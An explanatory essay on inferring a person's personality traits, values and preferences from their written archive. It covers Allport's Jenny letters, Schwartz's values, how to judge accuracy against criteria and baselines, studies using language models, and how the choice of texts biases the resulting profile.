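# Inferring a Person's Values from a Lifetime of Writing

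## What a written archive can be asked to reveal

A person's written archive is all of their writing that survives in readable form, private and public. In earlier generations this meant letters and diaries, and now it is mostly emails, chats, posts and notes to self. Psychologists were already studying single lives through such documents in the 1940s, but they could study only a few people because someone had to read it all. With language models, software can now read an archive of almost any length and turn it into a profile, meaning the set of traits, values, interests and preferences that a reader attributes to one person.

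People use those four words loosely, but the same page can be decent evidence for one and nearly worthless for another.

### Four claims about one writer

Take an invented case. Ruth is a freelance translator of fifty-two who has kept notebooks and email since college, and money turns up everywhere in them. Here are three entries from one winter:

- "Did the accounts again before bed. They balance. Still couldn't sleep."
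- "Turned down the staff job. Better paid, but I'd have to ask permission to see a dentist."
- "Bought the cheaper boiler."

A trait is a lasting tendency in how someone thinks, feels and behaves. The entry about the accounts looks like evidence of a trait, but it is hard to say which one, because going over sums that already balance could be the habit of an orderly person or a worried one. The textbook *The Balance of Personality* adds that someone who has a trait should show it in different situations and over time, which makes traits hard to identify from a page of writing. So a reader would want to know whether Ruth is just as careful about train times and other people's birthdays, and whether she was like this at thirty.

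A value is a broad goal that someone treats as important across situations, such as security or independence. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, stress that values are also standards people use to judge events and each other. Ruth applies such a standard in the entry about the job when she ranks not having to ask permission above pay. A program that counted money words would classify the sentence as a sign that she cares about money, which is nearly the opposite of what it shows.

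None of the three entries shows an interest in money, if an interest is a lasting attraction to a subject or activity. Ruth may find bookkeeping tedious and do it because nobody else will. Pages of notes on the South Sea Bubble, which she had read about for fun, would suggest an interest. Interests can also be extremely narrow. The encyclopedia article *Traits* gives the example of a passion for Brazilian butterflies, which so few people have to any degree that a scale for comparing people on it is not much use.

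Ruth's choice of boiler shows a preference, which is what someone would choose over something else in a given situation. This is the best supported of the four claims, but it generalizes the least. She took the cheaper boiler that winter, with that bank balance, but she might not take the cheaper flight, or the cheaper boiler in a better year. Ruth may also write about money simply because she is short of it. In that case, the frequency of the topic is a fact about her circumstances and doesn't belong in any of the four categories.

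### The Big Five and the ten values

Most research on traits uses the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). The list traces back to 1936, when Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert picked 17,953 words for distinctive personal behaviour out of an edition of Webster's dictionary, as OER Commons' *Personality Theory* recounts. Later researchers had people rate themselves or each other on far shorter lists of words, then looked for ratings that rose and fell together.

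Suppose, as *Traits* does, that a psychologist measures thirty kinds of courageous behaviour in two hundred people and finds that twelve of them rank people in much the same order while the other eighteen do not. The twelve make a usable trait, and "courage" in the ordinary sense is a mixture. Factor analysis looks for such groupings among many measures at once, searching for a small number of dimensions that account for the correlations. Raymond Cattell, who did much of the early work, believed he had found at least a dozen dimensions. Goldberg (1993), in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, reports that only five held up when other people reanalysed Cattell's variables.

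Researchers usually measure the five traits by self-report. On the Big Five Inventory, people rate how well short phrases describe them. The longer NEO inventories, by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, also give scores for facets, the narrower tendencies within each trait. Both kinds of score compare a person with other people, such as whether Ruth is more or less conscientious than most.

Values need a different kind of comparison, because nearly everyone thinks security and independence are both good, and people differ in which they put first when the two conflict. In the dominant theory in the field, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, each person therefore has an order of priority among values (Chen and Ye, 2025, *From Affect to Values*). Schwartz distinguishes ten values in four groups. The definitions below follow Fischer and colleagues, and the grouping follows Chen and Ye. Ruth might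 care about money because of any of the ten.

| Group | Value | What the person treats as important | What money could be for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | Being able to refuse a job |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | A year abroad |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure | Good restaurants |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by accepted social standards | A fee that proves she is good |
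| | Power | Control over people and resources | Being the one who pays, and decides |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Six months' rent in the bank |
| | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Never owing anybody anything |
| | Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Tithing |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to her | A nephew's tuition |
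| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Gifts to strangers |

Her notebooks would have been easier to classify with an older test, Allport's Study of Values. *Gordon Allport's humanistic trait models* (Enns, 2025) describes how the test had people rank statements to show the relative strength of six orientations, one of which was "economic". Schwartz has no such category. The closest match for wealth is power, but Schwartz defines a value by its goal, and money is usually a means to a goal.

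The ten values form a circle. Neighbours such as stimulation and self-direction have compatible goals, while values far apart, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. The theory can therefore make some predictions. If Ruth turned down the job because she puts self-direction first, then conformity, tradition and security should rank low for her. But she also loses sleep over her accounts, which suggests that she values security. That need not refute the theory, since Fischer and colleagues point out that people pursue conflicting values in different parts of life, such as achievement at work and benevolence at home. They also cite research in which power and hedonism went together across people but were unrelated within specific situations. The circle describes how people differ in life generally, so it may not fit what someone writes in a single email.

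The two main questionnaires are the Schwartz Value Survey and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In the first, people rate named values as guiding principles in their own lives. In the second, they read short descriptions of imaginary people and mark how much each one is like them. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle more finely, into nineteen values. They split power, for example, into dominance over people and control of resources, a useful distinction for understanding a writer like Ruth. Across samples, people typically rank benevolence highest, with self-direction and universalism next, so someone who guessed that Ruth puts the people close to her first would probably be right, even without reading her notebooks.

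### Letters from Jenny

Allport helped start the counting of trait words, but he thought a list of common traits could at best approximate a person. He wanted to find the few characteristics, five to ten in Enns's account, that one would mention in a careful letter of recommendation, each in the form it takes in that individual. His best-known attempt to find them in a single life used a written archive.

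Between 1926 and 1938, a woman whom Allport called Jenny Gove Masterson wrote about three hundred letters to a young married couple, "Glenn" and "Isabel". She was 58 when she began and 70 at the end. Glenn had been her son's college roommate. Enns mistakenly says the letters went to the son and his wife. Allport used the letters in his teaching for years. They appeared in a psychology journal and then, with his analysis, as a book, Masterson's *Letters from Jenny* (1965).

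Allport had 36 people read the letters and describe her. They used 198 different trait words, many of them near-synonyms, which Allport sorted into eight clusters: quarrelsome and suspicious, self-centred, independent, dramatic, artistic, aggressive, cynical and morbid, and sentimental. Jeffrey Paige then analysed the same letters by computer. His program assigned words to categories, and a factor analysis identified the categories that tended to occur together. He also arrived at eight factors: aggression, possessiveness, need for affiliation, need for autonomy, need for acceptance by family, sexuality, sentience (pleasure in the senses and in art) and martyrdom. The match is loose in places, and sexuality has no counterpart among the judges' clusters, but the two lists recognisably describe the same woman.

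Before Paige, Alfred Baldwin had tallied by hand, in 1942, which topics and feelings Jenny brought up together. *Modern Text Mining of Gordon Allport's Classic Study* (Gorman and Zhu, 2017) reported that modern software replicated both men's findings and found new themes. The four readings, made over seventy-five years, agree fairly well.

The four readings show that Jenny's letters contain a pattern that different methods can find, but not that the pattern describes Jenny accurately. All four started from the same three hundred letters. If she was bitter when writing to Glenn and Isabel but easy company at the shop counter, the readings would have come out the same. Only evidence independent of the letters, such as accounts from her landlord, employers or son, could have exposed the mistake, and none of the readings used any. Allport warned that personal documents are neither representative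 samples nor objective. Jenny's letters come from twelve years late in her life and went to one household, so they are a thin basis for claims about the other fifty-eight years.

The agreement also covers only the adjectives used to describe Jenny. Allport interpreted her letters in existential, Jungian, Adlerian and Freudian terms, and readers could not agree on whether she was normal. A reader can be fairly sure that she sounds quarrelsome and still have no idea what she wanted. This is an awkward precedent for inferring values from an archive, because values are about what a person wants.

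### How much of a person is in the text

Nobody knows how much an ideal reader could recover from a person's writing. In Dan Simmons's novel *Hyperion*, machines rebuild the poet John Keats from his writing, even recovering childhood memories. The blogger philosophybear takes this possibility seriously in *Project Hyperion Part I*. They guess that a large body of writing, together with the writer's DNA, would eventually be enough to reconstruct most of a psyche, though specific memories might not be recoverable. They then try to estimate a lower bound using crude tools.

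LUAR is a program that turns prose into 512 numbers, mostly describing its style. Given new writing by one of a hundred thousand Reddit users, it ranks the true author among its top eight candidates 65% of the time. Writing can therefore identify people very well, but that doesn't show that it reveals their temperament. As philosophybear points out, fingerprints also identify people very well, and they don't reveal temperament.

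To study temperament, researchers sampled nearly 20,000 words from each of 199 English authors born between 1830 and 1880, taking fifteen passages per book from about a dozen books. A program called LUAR measured the style, and a second program measured the subject matter. Because the authors are dead and cannot take personality tests, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 rated each one on the HEXACO traits, a six-part relative of the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. A statistical model then used the measurements of their prose to predict the ratings of authors it had not been trained on. After correction for measurement noise, it accounted for 68% of the differences between authors in emotionality, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.82.

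Philosophybear does not believe this figure, because the Jenny problem applies here too. Claude's picture of these authors came partly from their books, and so did the biographers'. If everyone assumes that a writer of anguished novels was anguished himself, his ratings will match his prose whether or not he was. Claude's ratings were almost perfectly consistent from run to run, with a reliability of about 0.98, but consistency does not remove this problem. Claude gave a middling honesty-humility score to Eden Phillpotts, who allegedly abused his daughter. Philosophybear suspects the score was off because the allegation came out late, after biographers had formed their view of him. Another hint of the problem is that the prose measurements predicted emotionality almost a quarter less well when Claude had to give reasons for its ratings, perhaps because reasoning made it rely more on the writer's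 life and less on the reputation of the books.

On Reddit, the same methods barely detected personality but did much better on affiliation. The only personality labels were users' self-reported Myers-Briggs types. These users had written about 2,500 words each on average, and their median comment was 21 words long. Given one regular of a socialist forum and one of a general chat forum, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 88% of the time, using only their posts on forums unrelated to politics. Philosophybear thinks much of that accuracy reflects demographics and subculture.

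It is hard to say how far these results carry over to someone's private files. A lifetime's archive can be many times longer than the samples of the Victorian authors, but much of it consists of messages more like the Reddit comments, and no biographer has studied it. Tools like LUAR also discard most of what a current language model would pick up, so they probably understate how much can be recovered about style and affiliation. The experiment barely changes the minimum we can expect to recover about personality, because its best result may measure an author's reputation rather than personality.

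### What an agent needs to know

A smaller question is already practical, because software agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, can have access to that person's mail and documents. An agent booking travel for Ruth only has to work out whether she would accept a six-hour layover to save eighty pounds, which doesn't require reconstructing her psyche. She may have written down the answer. More likely, the archive holds thirty years of remarks about money, from which the agent could infer that she is frugal, or anxious, or saving so that she can afford to please herself. These conclusions would lead to different tickets, so the question is which of them the agent may draw from her files, and with how much confidence.

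Answering it takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to define what counts as an accurate description of Ruth, since a method's accuracy can't be measured without that definition. The second is to choose which writing to read, because notebooks, invoices and messages to a sister will give different impressions of her. Only then does it make sense to estimate her traits, then her values, and then the interests, opinions and choices that an agent would use. Most studies of such estimates rely on short texts, often with older models, so each result should be reported with its word count and method. Ruth also changed over the decades the archive covers, and she wrote much of it with a reader in mind. Both facts affect when an agent should act on what it has inferred, and what Ruth should be able to see, correct or refuse.

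## Choosing a standard for judging accuracy

Suppose a program reads Ruth's notebooks and email and concludes that she is an anxious person. Ruth says she isn't. Her sister says she obviously is. Her medical records don't mention anxiety, but she went over her accounts again last night. Whether the program is right depends on which of these is the standard, and psychologists have never settled which to use. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, many of them avoided research on accuracy for about thirty years after 1955. They did so mainly because nobody could say how to tell whether a judgment was right without setting one person's opinion against another's.

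Researchers check an inference from text against an independent measure, which they call the criterion. There are five serious candidates, and each has a different weakness.

### Five possible criteria

The usual choice is self-report, in which the writer fills in a questionnaire. For some traits it is hard to improve on. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) argued that people should judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as neuroticism, and less accurately on traits that attract a lot of praise or blame. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that some people overrated their own intelligence and looks while others underrated them, so self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. People close to them gave generous ratings but still rated the smarter people higher.

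General vanity doesn't explain this. The meta-analysis *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, which covered 33,033 people, found that average self-ratings on the Big Five nearly matched average ratings by others. Overratings and underratings cancel out in an average, so a questionnaire can be unbiased for a group and still be wrong about Ruth.

Self-report also has a weakness specific to this subject, because the same person wrote the text and answered the questionnaire used to judge accuracy. If Ruth likes to think of herself as carefree, she may write carefree emails and also tick the carefree boxes. The program would then match her questionnaire by detecting her self-image.

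Asking people who know the writer, whom researchers call informants, avoids that problem. Informants can judge both values and traits. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) found a median correlation between self-ratings and informants' ratings of .47 for Schwartz's four groups of values and .51 for the Big Five. But informants usually like the person they describe, and *A More Complete Picture of Personality* (Borkenau and Leising, 2016) reviews evidence that liking makes descriptions more positive and more alike. The correlation between their ratings also can't show whether Ruth or her sister is mistaken when they disagree.

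One way to compare the accuracy of self-ratings and informants' ratings is to test both against something neither rater controls. Oltmanns, Ruggero and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Personality in the Mental and Physical Health*, studied 283 people who had worked at the site of the September 11 attacks. Each responder named an informant, usually a spouse, and both rated the responder's personality. For body mass index and daily steps recorded by a motion sensor, the informants' ratings accounted for everything the self-ratings did and more. The self-ratings did better on stressful events and everyday functioning, but interviewers had learned about those from the responders themselves, which may have favoured self-report. Both kinds of rating helped to predict psychiatric diagnoses and treatment costs.

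Behaviour is therefore a useful criterion, but it rarely shows why someone acted. Step counts depend on people's jobs and the health of their knees as well as on temperament, and Ruth's choice of boiler depended on her bank balance. Behaviour is most useful when there is a lot of it. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) lists studies that link self-reported values to voting, purchases, university majors and doctors' choice of specialty, which suggests that people act, at least to some extent, on the values they report in questionnaires.

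Later outcomes in a person's life, such as a diagnosis or a divorce, are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. According to the University of Michigan, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) found that personality scores a language model assigned from people's everyday words were related to whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. But outcomes have many causes, so a correct description of someone may fail to predict any of them. The writer may also have mentioned the outcome in the archive, in which case a program could appear to predict a divorce when it has only read about it in emails to a solicitor.

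The last possible standard is whether the person endorses the profile on reflection. Ruth reads her profile and the passages behind it, thinks about it for a week and says whether she accepts it. This is a poor test of traits, because people tend to accept descriptions that are flattering or that fit nearly everyone, and she might accept a claim just because it is worded confidently. For values and preferences, though, her considered judgment has an authority that the other standards lack. If Ruth still says after that week that she would pay eighty pounds to avoid a layover, her sister's opinion of what she would pay hardly matters.

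The right standard depends on the claim. For traits, it would be best to use ratings from several people who know the writer, plus some record of the writer's behaviour. For values, it would be best to use a questionnaire plus real choices in which two values conflicted. An agent that infers a preference about flights can check it by showing the person the options and letting them choose. Most studies use self-report for everything because it is cheap, and "accurate" in their abstracts usually means "agrees with the writer's own questionnaire".

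### What a correlation means for two people

Researchers usually express that agreement as a validity correlation, the correlation across people between scores inferred from text and the criterion. A value of 0 means that the two are unrelated and 1 means that they line up perfectly, but .3 is hard to picture. It helps to imagine picking two people at random and asking the program which of them is more conscientious. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the program orders the pair as the criterion does is

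1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The formula comes from geometry. The difference between the two people on the inferred score and the difference between them on the criterion also correlate at *r*, so one can draw these differences as two arrows separated by the angle whose cosine is *r*. The chance that the program ranks the two people in the wrong order is that angle divided by 180 degrees. The angle is 90 degrees at *r* = 0, so the program is wrong half the time, and 60 degrees at *r* = .5, so it is wrong a third of the time.

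| Validity correlation | Chance of ordering two people correctly | How much the text narrows the likely range for one person |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | 53% | under 1% |
| .3 | 60% | 5% |
| .5 | 67% | 13% |
| .7 | 75% | 29% |
| .9 | 86% | 56% |

An agent working for Ruth doesn't need to rank her against anyone, so the last column, 1 − √(1 − *r*²), matters more to it. A correlation of .5 would be a good result in this field, about as high as the agreement between people and those who know them well. Yet it leaves the range of plausible scores for Ruth nearly as wide as before anyone read her notebooks. The validity correlation also doesn't reflect the overall level of the scores, so it wouldn't change if a program rated every writer a full point too anxious.

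### Correcting for unreliable measures

Some of the disagreement between a program and a questionnaire is noise. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same person the same score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an unreliable measure can't correlate highly with anything. Psychologists therefore often estimate what the correlation would be if both measures were free of noise:

corrected *r* = *r* / √(reliability of the text score × reliability of the criterion)

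Suppose scores from text correlate at .30 with a questionnaire, and the two measures have reliabilities of .60 and .85. Dividing .30 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, about .71, gives a corrected correlation of .42. The chance of ordering two people correctly rises from 60% to 64%. The same correction raised the correlations in Dobewall and colleagues' study from around .5 to above .65.

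The uncorrected figure also cannot exceed the square root in the formula. *Beyond rating scales* (Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz, 2023) reports that language models of the BERT generation, which dates from 2018, predicted rating-scale scores with correlations of up to .85, which it calls a theoretical upper limit. The participants had written a few words or a short paragraph in answer to a question about what the scale measured, and a diary rarely contains anything so direct.

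The correction is legitimate for testing whether two underlying characteristics are related, but it is misleading to present the corrected figure as a tool's accuracy, because an agent has to use the noisy score it has. If only the questionnaire's noise is irrelevant, the correction should cover that noise alone, which gives .33 in the example.

The correction also depends on using the right kind of reliability. Claude rated philosophybear's Victorian authors almost identically from run to run, but that doesn't show how much a rating would change if the model based it on different books by the same author. Using run-to-run consistency as the reliability could therefore make the correction too small. If the reliability estimate is too low, the correction is too large. With an observed correlation of .40 and reliabilities of .30 and .50, the formula gives 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation.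 The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If Ruth's carefree self-image affects both her emails and her questionnaire answers, the correction will inflate an agreement that was already partly false.

### Describing the average person

A profile can also agree with its criterion because people are alike. Borkenau and Leising invent a man called Tim, who scores 5 out of 9 for laziness, 7 for self-assurance and 7 for friendliness. The average person scores 3, 6 and 8. Tim's scores correlate with the average person's at .92, so a stranger who described the average person would seem to know Tim rather well. But the stranger would lack distinctive accuracy, which means getting right how a person differs from the average, and would miss that Tim is lazier, a bit more self-assured and a bit less friendly.

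Values are especially prone to this problem because the usual ranking, with benevolence first, appears in most of the world. Schwartz and Bardi compared the average ratings of the ten values in samples from thirteen nations, and each nation's ratings correlated at .92, on average, with those of the others. Individuals vary more than national averages do, but a model can still predict an individual's answers fairly well from what people in general say. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey without telling it anything about the respondents. Its answers were compared with those of a thousand real people, one person at a time, and the average correlation was .58. Giving the model each person's demographic profile raised this only to .61.

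That .58 is a no-text baseline, the accuracy a model reaches without reading anything the person wrote. It is a correlation across questions for one person, whereas a validity correlation is calculated across people for one characteristic. The two can look alike in a paper's abstract, but a model that gives everybody identical answers can reach a .58 correlation across questions without being able to rank any two people on a characteristic.

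Word counts can identify a group's top value and still be poor at distinguishing its members. Fischer and colleagues counted value words in short autobiographical stories, and benevolence ranked first, as it did in the writers' questionnaires. But when they compared writers on the same value, the correlations between word counts and questionnaire scores averaged .07 in one group of 106 people and .12 in another of 152. At .07, the word counts would order two writers correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

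The psychologist Lee Cronbach considered a judge who predicts how several people will answer several questions in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), a report that became a well-known article in 1955. He used algebra to split the judge's average squared error into four components.

| Component | What the judge has to get right | Example |
|---|---|---|
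| Elevation | The general level of everyone's answers | People mostly tick 4, not 3 |
| Differential elevation | Who gives higher answers overall | Ruth ticks high numbers on everything |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which items people in general rate higher | Most people put honesty above wealth |
| Differential accuracy | Where one person departs from the rest on one item, once the other three are out of the way | Ruth rates independence high even for her |

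A program that knows nothing about Ruth can do well on elevation and stereotype accuracy. Cronbach illustrated the method with eight applicants for an interviewing job, who interviewed each other and then guessed each other's answers. Their guesses about which items would get higher ratings had an average correlation of .74 with the truth, but their guesses about how the applicants differed from one another were much less accurate. Cronbach acknowledged that eight people were too few to prove much, but the example shows why a single accuracy score is hard to interpret.

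Cronbach also showed that a judge with some insight can do worse than a judge with none. Let the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, let the judge's estimates have a standard deviation of *s*, and let the two correlate at *r*. If the judge gets the average right, the average squared error is 1 + *s*² − 2*rs*. Someone who calls everybody average has *s* = 0 and an error of 1. A judge with a validity of .40 who spreads the estimates as widely as people really differ has *s* = 1 and a larger error of 1.2. The error is smallest when *s* equals *r*, which for this judge gives .84. So a program with a validity of .40 that finds Ruth's prose two standard deviations more anxious than average should rate her only .8 standard deviations above average. Its estimates should cluster near the average, and a profile that describes its subject as highly unusual needs strong evidence.

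### A test on 125 Facebook users

In November 2026, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues applied the no-text baseline to the Big Five in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. A digital twin is a model that receives data about one person and has to answer or choose as that person would. Here, the model received a person's Facebook posts and had to fill in a sixty-item personality questionnaire as that person would.

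The posts came from MyPersonality, a Facebook app whose users took personality tests and agreed to share their data. It closed to researchers around 2018 amid privacy concerns, but a small part of the data is still public. Di Cursi and colleagues kept the users with at least 25 posts, which left 125 people with an average of 867 words each. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and three small open models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered the questionnaire with and without the posts, in some runs one item at a time and in others all at once. They converted the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and measured how far these were, on average, from the users' own scores. For comparison, they also drew scores at random from the distribution in an older online sample of more than 130,000 people.

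For openness, GPT-4 was off by .50 when it read the posts and answered one item at a time. Without the posts it was off by .58, and the random draws were off by .68. Reading the posts seems to have helped a little, but the most accurate guesses came from Gemma and Llama, which were off by .47 without reading any posts.

The random draws are also easier to beat than they sound. When scores are roughly normal, a random draw misses by about 1.4 times as much as guessing the average every time. The users' openness scores had a standard deviation of .62, so guessing the group's average for all 125 would typically have been off by about .5, the same as GPT-4 with the posts.

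The average also hides large differences between users. GPT-4 was off by about 1.1 for the quarter of users lowest in openness, .4 for the middle half and .2 for the top quarter. Users in this sample were very open, with a median of 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rated everybody as fairly open would produce much the same pattern. Di Cursi and colleagues treat large errors at the extremes as a sign of weak personalisation, which is only partly fair, because Cronbach's result implies that any sensible estimate from thin evidence will miss most badly at the extremes. The difference between 1.1 and .2 is a better sign, because cautious estimates centred on the right average would miss by similar amounts at both ends.

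A validity correlation would have shown whether GPT-4 at least scored the more open users above the less open ones. The researchers left correlations out because they considered them less informative when scores vary so little.

Reading a user's posts reduced error most when the models answered all sixty items at once. Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to .68, and Mistral's on extraversion from 1.32 to .88. But Llama's default answers must have been very odd, because Gemma's error on agreeableness was only .57 without any posts. Perhaps anybody's posts would have led Llama to give more typical answers. Giving each model some other user's posts would have tested this, but the study compared only the user's own posts with none. The most convincing improvement was GPT-4's on agreeableness, which extended to the least agreeable users.

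In another condition, the models received a user's true Big Five scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 gave answers that fit the scores for extraversion and neuroticism at every level, but did less well on the other three traits. The open models still had trouble with unusual people. Some of the error in the main experiment may therefore come from the models' difficulty in turning known traits into matching answers, which a program that estimated the traits directly would avoid.

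The most important finding for a lifetime's archive is that giving GPT-4 more text did not steadily reduce its errors. Di Cursi and colleagues gave it the six longest texts in growing portions. Some errors fell, others stayed flat or fluctuated, and a few on neuroticism rose. On the longest text, the open models were more erratic than GPT-4, and Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words. These results are a reason not to assume that more text produces a better profile, but they are weak evidence that more text doesn't help, because six people are too few to reveal a gradual improvement.

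It also provides little evidence about an archive like Ruth's, which might run to millions of words and include notebooks that nobody else was supposed to read. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the open models in 2023 and 2024, and Di Cursi and colleagues expect newer models to handle long texts better. A current model might beat the no-text baseline comfortably with such an archive, but anyone who claims this should report the baseline.

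### A checklist for accuracy claims

1. **What was the criterion?** It should suit the claim, and nobody should have derived it from the same writing.
2. **How much text, of what kind, and which model?** A result from 900 words of Facebook posts and a 2023 model may not hold for a diary and a current one, in either direction.
3. **Does the correlation run across people or across questions?** Only a correlation across people shows that the program can tell one writer from another.
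4. **Is the figure corrected for unreliability?** If so, look for the uncorrected one, and for how the researchers estimated reliability.
5. **How well would a guesser do?** The minimum is the same model without the text and a constant guess at the group's average. Another writer's text is a stricter test. A percentage also needs a chance level, since "80% accurate" is no achievement if 80% of the sample falls in one category.
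6. **How large are the errors for unusual people, and do they lean one way?**
7. **How many people were in the test, and had the program seen any of them before?** A program can memorise the people it learned from.
8. **How wide is the range for one person?** A claim about Ruth should come with the scores that remain plausible for her after the reading.

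## Selecting the writing to analyse

An accuracy figure describes a method applied to a particular selection of writing. Ruth's archive is a biased sample of her life. She writes to clients every day, phones her closest friend instead of emailing her, and opens her notebook mostly when she can't sleep. Analysing the whole archive doesn't remove this bias, because the amount of each kind of writing depends on what she had to write down and what survived. Someone still has to decide what to include and how much weight to give each part.

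### Which kinds of writing to include

The kind of writing can affect word choice more than the differences between people do. In *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, Haber (2015) used LIWC, a program that sorts common English words into categories such as pronouns, work and religion, to analyse tweets, Enron emails, and the blogs, forum posts and wiki edits of employees at another large firm. Across these sources, 54 of the 68 categories showed large differences in average use. Swearing was seventy times as common on Twitter as in the business writing. These differences carried over into the scores for Big Five traits and Schwartz's values calculated from the word counts, so an openness score that was high for Twitter would have been low for a wiki. Haber concludes that scores from different media can't be compared without adjusting for what is normal in each.

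Haber could not follow the same people from one medium to another. *VIKI* (Treves, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2025) compared posts by 100 technology workers who used both LinkedIn and X. Google's Gemini scored each person's traits from 1 to 5, separately for each site, and 78% of the people shifted by at least a point on at least one trait. That figure proves little by itself, because Gemini's typical error was about 1.1 points when checked against questionnaires, and LinkedIn supplied only about ten posts per person. But average neuroticism was 1.8 on LinkedIn and 2.9 on X, and random error wouldn't push nearly everyone's score the same way. Either people show more distress on X or Gemini mistakes the usual tone of X for neuroticism, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

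The same trait can also look different in different genres. In *PsychAdapter* (2024), a language model imitating disagreeable people wrote coarse tweets but polite blog posts. Polite client emails alone are therefore weak evidence that Ruth is agreeable. It makes sense to include every genre she wrote in and to score each one separately against other people's writing in that genre. This is easy for email but hard for private notebooks, which few people give to researchers.

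### A thousand work emails and ten diary entries

Suppose one year of Ruth's archive contains a thousand work emails, 150 messages to her sister and ten diary entries. A program scores each group for two of Schwartz's values, conformity (not upsetting others) and self-direction (independence). The invented scores below are in standard deviations from the average for that kind of writing.

| Part of the archive | Words | Conformity | Self-direction |
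|---|---|---|---|
| Work emails | 90,000 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Messages to her sister | 6,000 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Diary entries | 4,000 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| **Profile weighted by word count** | 100,000 | **+0.83** | **−0.36** |
| **Profile weighted by life domain** | 100,000 | **−0.17** | **+0.50** |

When Ruth's writing is weighted by word count, she appears to care most about not upsetting people and little about independence. Giving work, family and private life equal weight reverses the order. An agent using the first profile might have urged her to take the staff job she turned down.

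Weighting by word count gives a precise account of how Ruth writes at work, where she is paid to be accommodating. Weighting the three domains equally comes closer to describing her in general, but a third of the result then depends on 4,000 words. If random error shrinks with the square root of the word count, equal weighting slightly more than doubles the error here. The equal weights are also arbitrary, because nobody knows how much weight work should get in describing a person.

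Keeping the three scores separate and combining them to suit the question is safer. An agent should rely on the work emails when drafting replies to clients, but not when helping Ruth think about a job offer. A language model that reads all the writing at once also weights the parts, but nobody can see how, which is another reason to have it read each part separately.

One could instead select only the informative passages. *Prompt-based Personality Profiling* (2024) argues that programs should learn to tell an author's relevant posts from misleading ones. This would help by discarding Ruth's invoices. But searching for passages about worry will make almost any writer look worried, so whoever selects the passages should fix the rule before seeing any scores.

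### Other people's words

Ruth's sent mail contains many sentences she didn't write. Haber dropped retweets, forwarded messages and the quoted text in replies. Leaving such text in can make a method look better than it is. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested how well programs could identify who wrote Enron emails, before and after removing sign-offs and quoted text. Accuracy fell from 94% to 85% for a program that used word and character patterns, and from 71% to 58% for LUAR, the style-measuring program from the Reddit study, so some of the original accuracy had come from the removed text rather than the writer's style.

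Formatting can also distort a program's results. In *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub*, van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman (2021) studied the comments that software developers leave on each other's work. On GitHub, an exclamation mark is part of the code for inserting an image, and one of the tools they tested could have counted it as a sign of neuroticism. They also found that some "contributors" with enormous amounts of repetitive text were bots.

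Labelling quoted text is better than deleting it, since a reply of "Absolutely not" means nothing without the question it answers. The program can then read the quotation for context but score only Ruth's words. She chose every English word in her translations, but the opinions belong to the original authors, so the translations may be evidence of her style and are no evidence of her values. The opinions in her dictated messages are hers, but the punctuation and some mistranscribed words come from the software. A grant application she wrote with two colleagues should stay out unless the draft history shows who contributed what.

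### Missing and destroyed writing

Treves and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see posts users had deleted. Every archive is missing some text, and the reason matters. If a thief took Ruth's laptop, the loss has little to do with what was on it. But if she burned the notebooks from a bad year, they are missing because of what they contained, and the surviving pages will make her life look calmer than it was.

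Whoever builds the profile should therefore make a grid of word counts by year and area of life, and ask Ruth about the empty cells. She may remember that an employer closed an account in 2004, or that she and her sister shared a flat for three years and had no reason to write to each other. Without a record of these explanations, a program can easily take a gap in the writing as a sign that Ruth didn't care about that part of her life.

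### Answers to questions and text found in the wild

Some of the most impressive accuracy figures come from text that answers a psychologist's questions, but most of the archive doesn't. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (2022), Kjell, Sikström and colleagues asked 608 American adults whether they were satisfied with their lives overall and whether they were in harmony. Participants answered each question once with ten descriptive words and once in free text, then filled in a rating scale for each topic. A statistical model built on BERT predicted scores on the matching scale from one free-text answer of about seventy words, with a correlation of .74. Using all four answers, about 165 words in total, raised the correlation to .80 for satisfaction and .85 for harmony.

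Kjell and colleagues cite earlier studies that used social media posts and reached .57 for life satisfaction and .31 to .42 for personality. The fairest comparison is between .80 and .57, because both concern life satisfaction. The direct question still did better, even though 165 words is far less than most people post.

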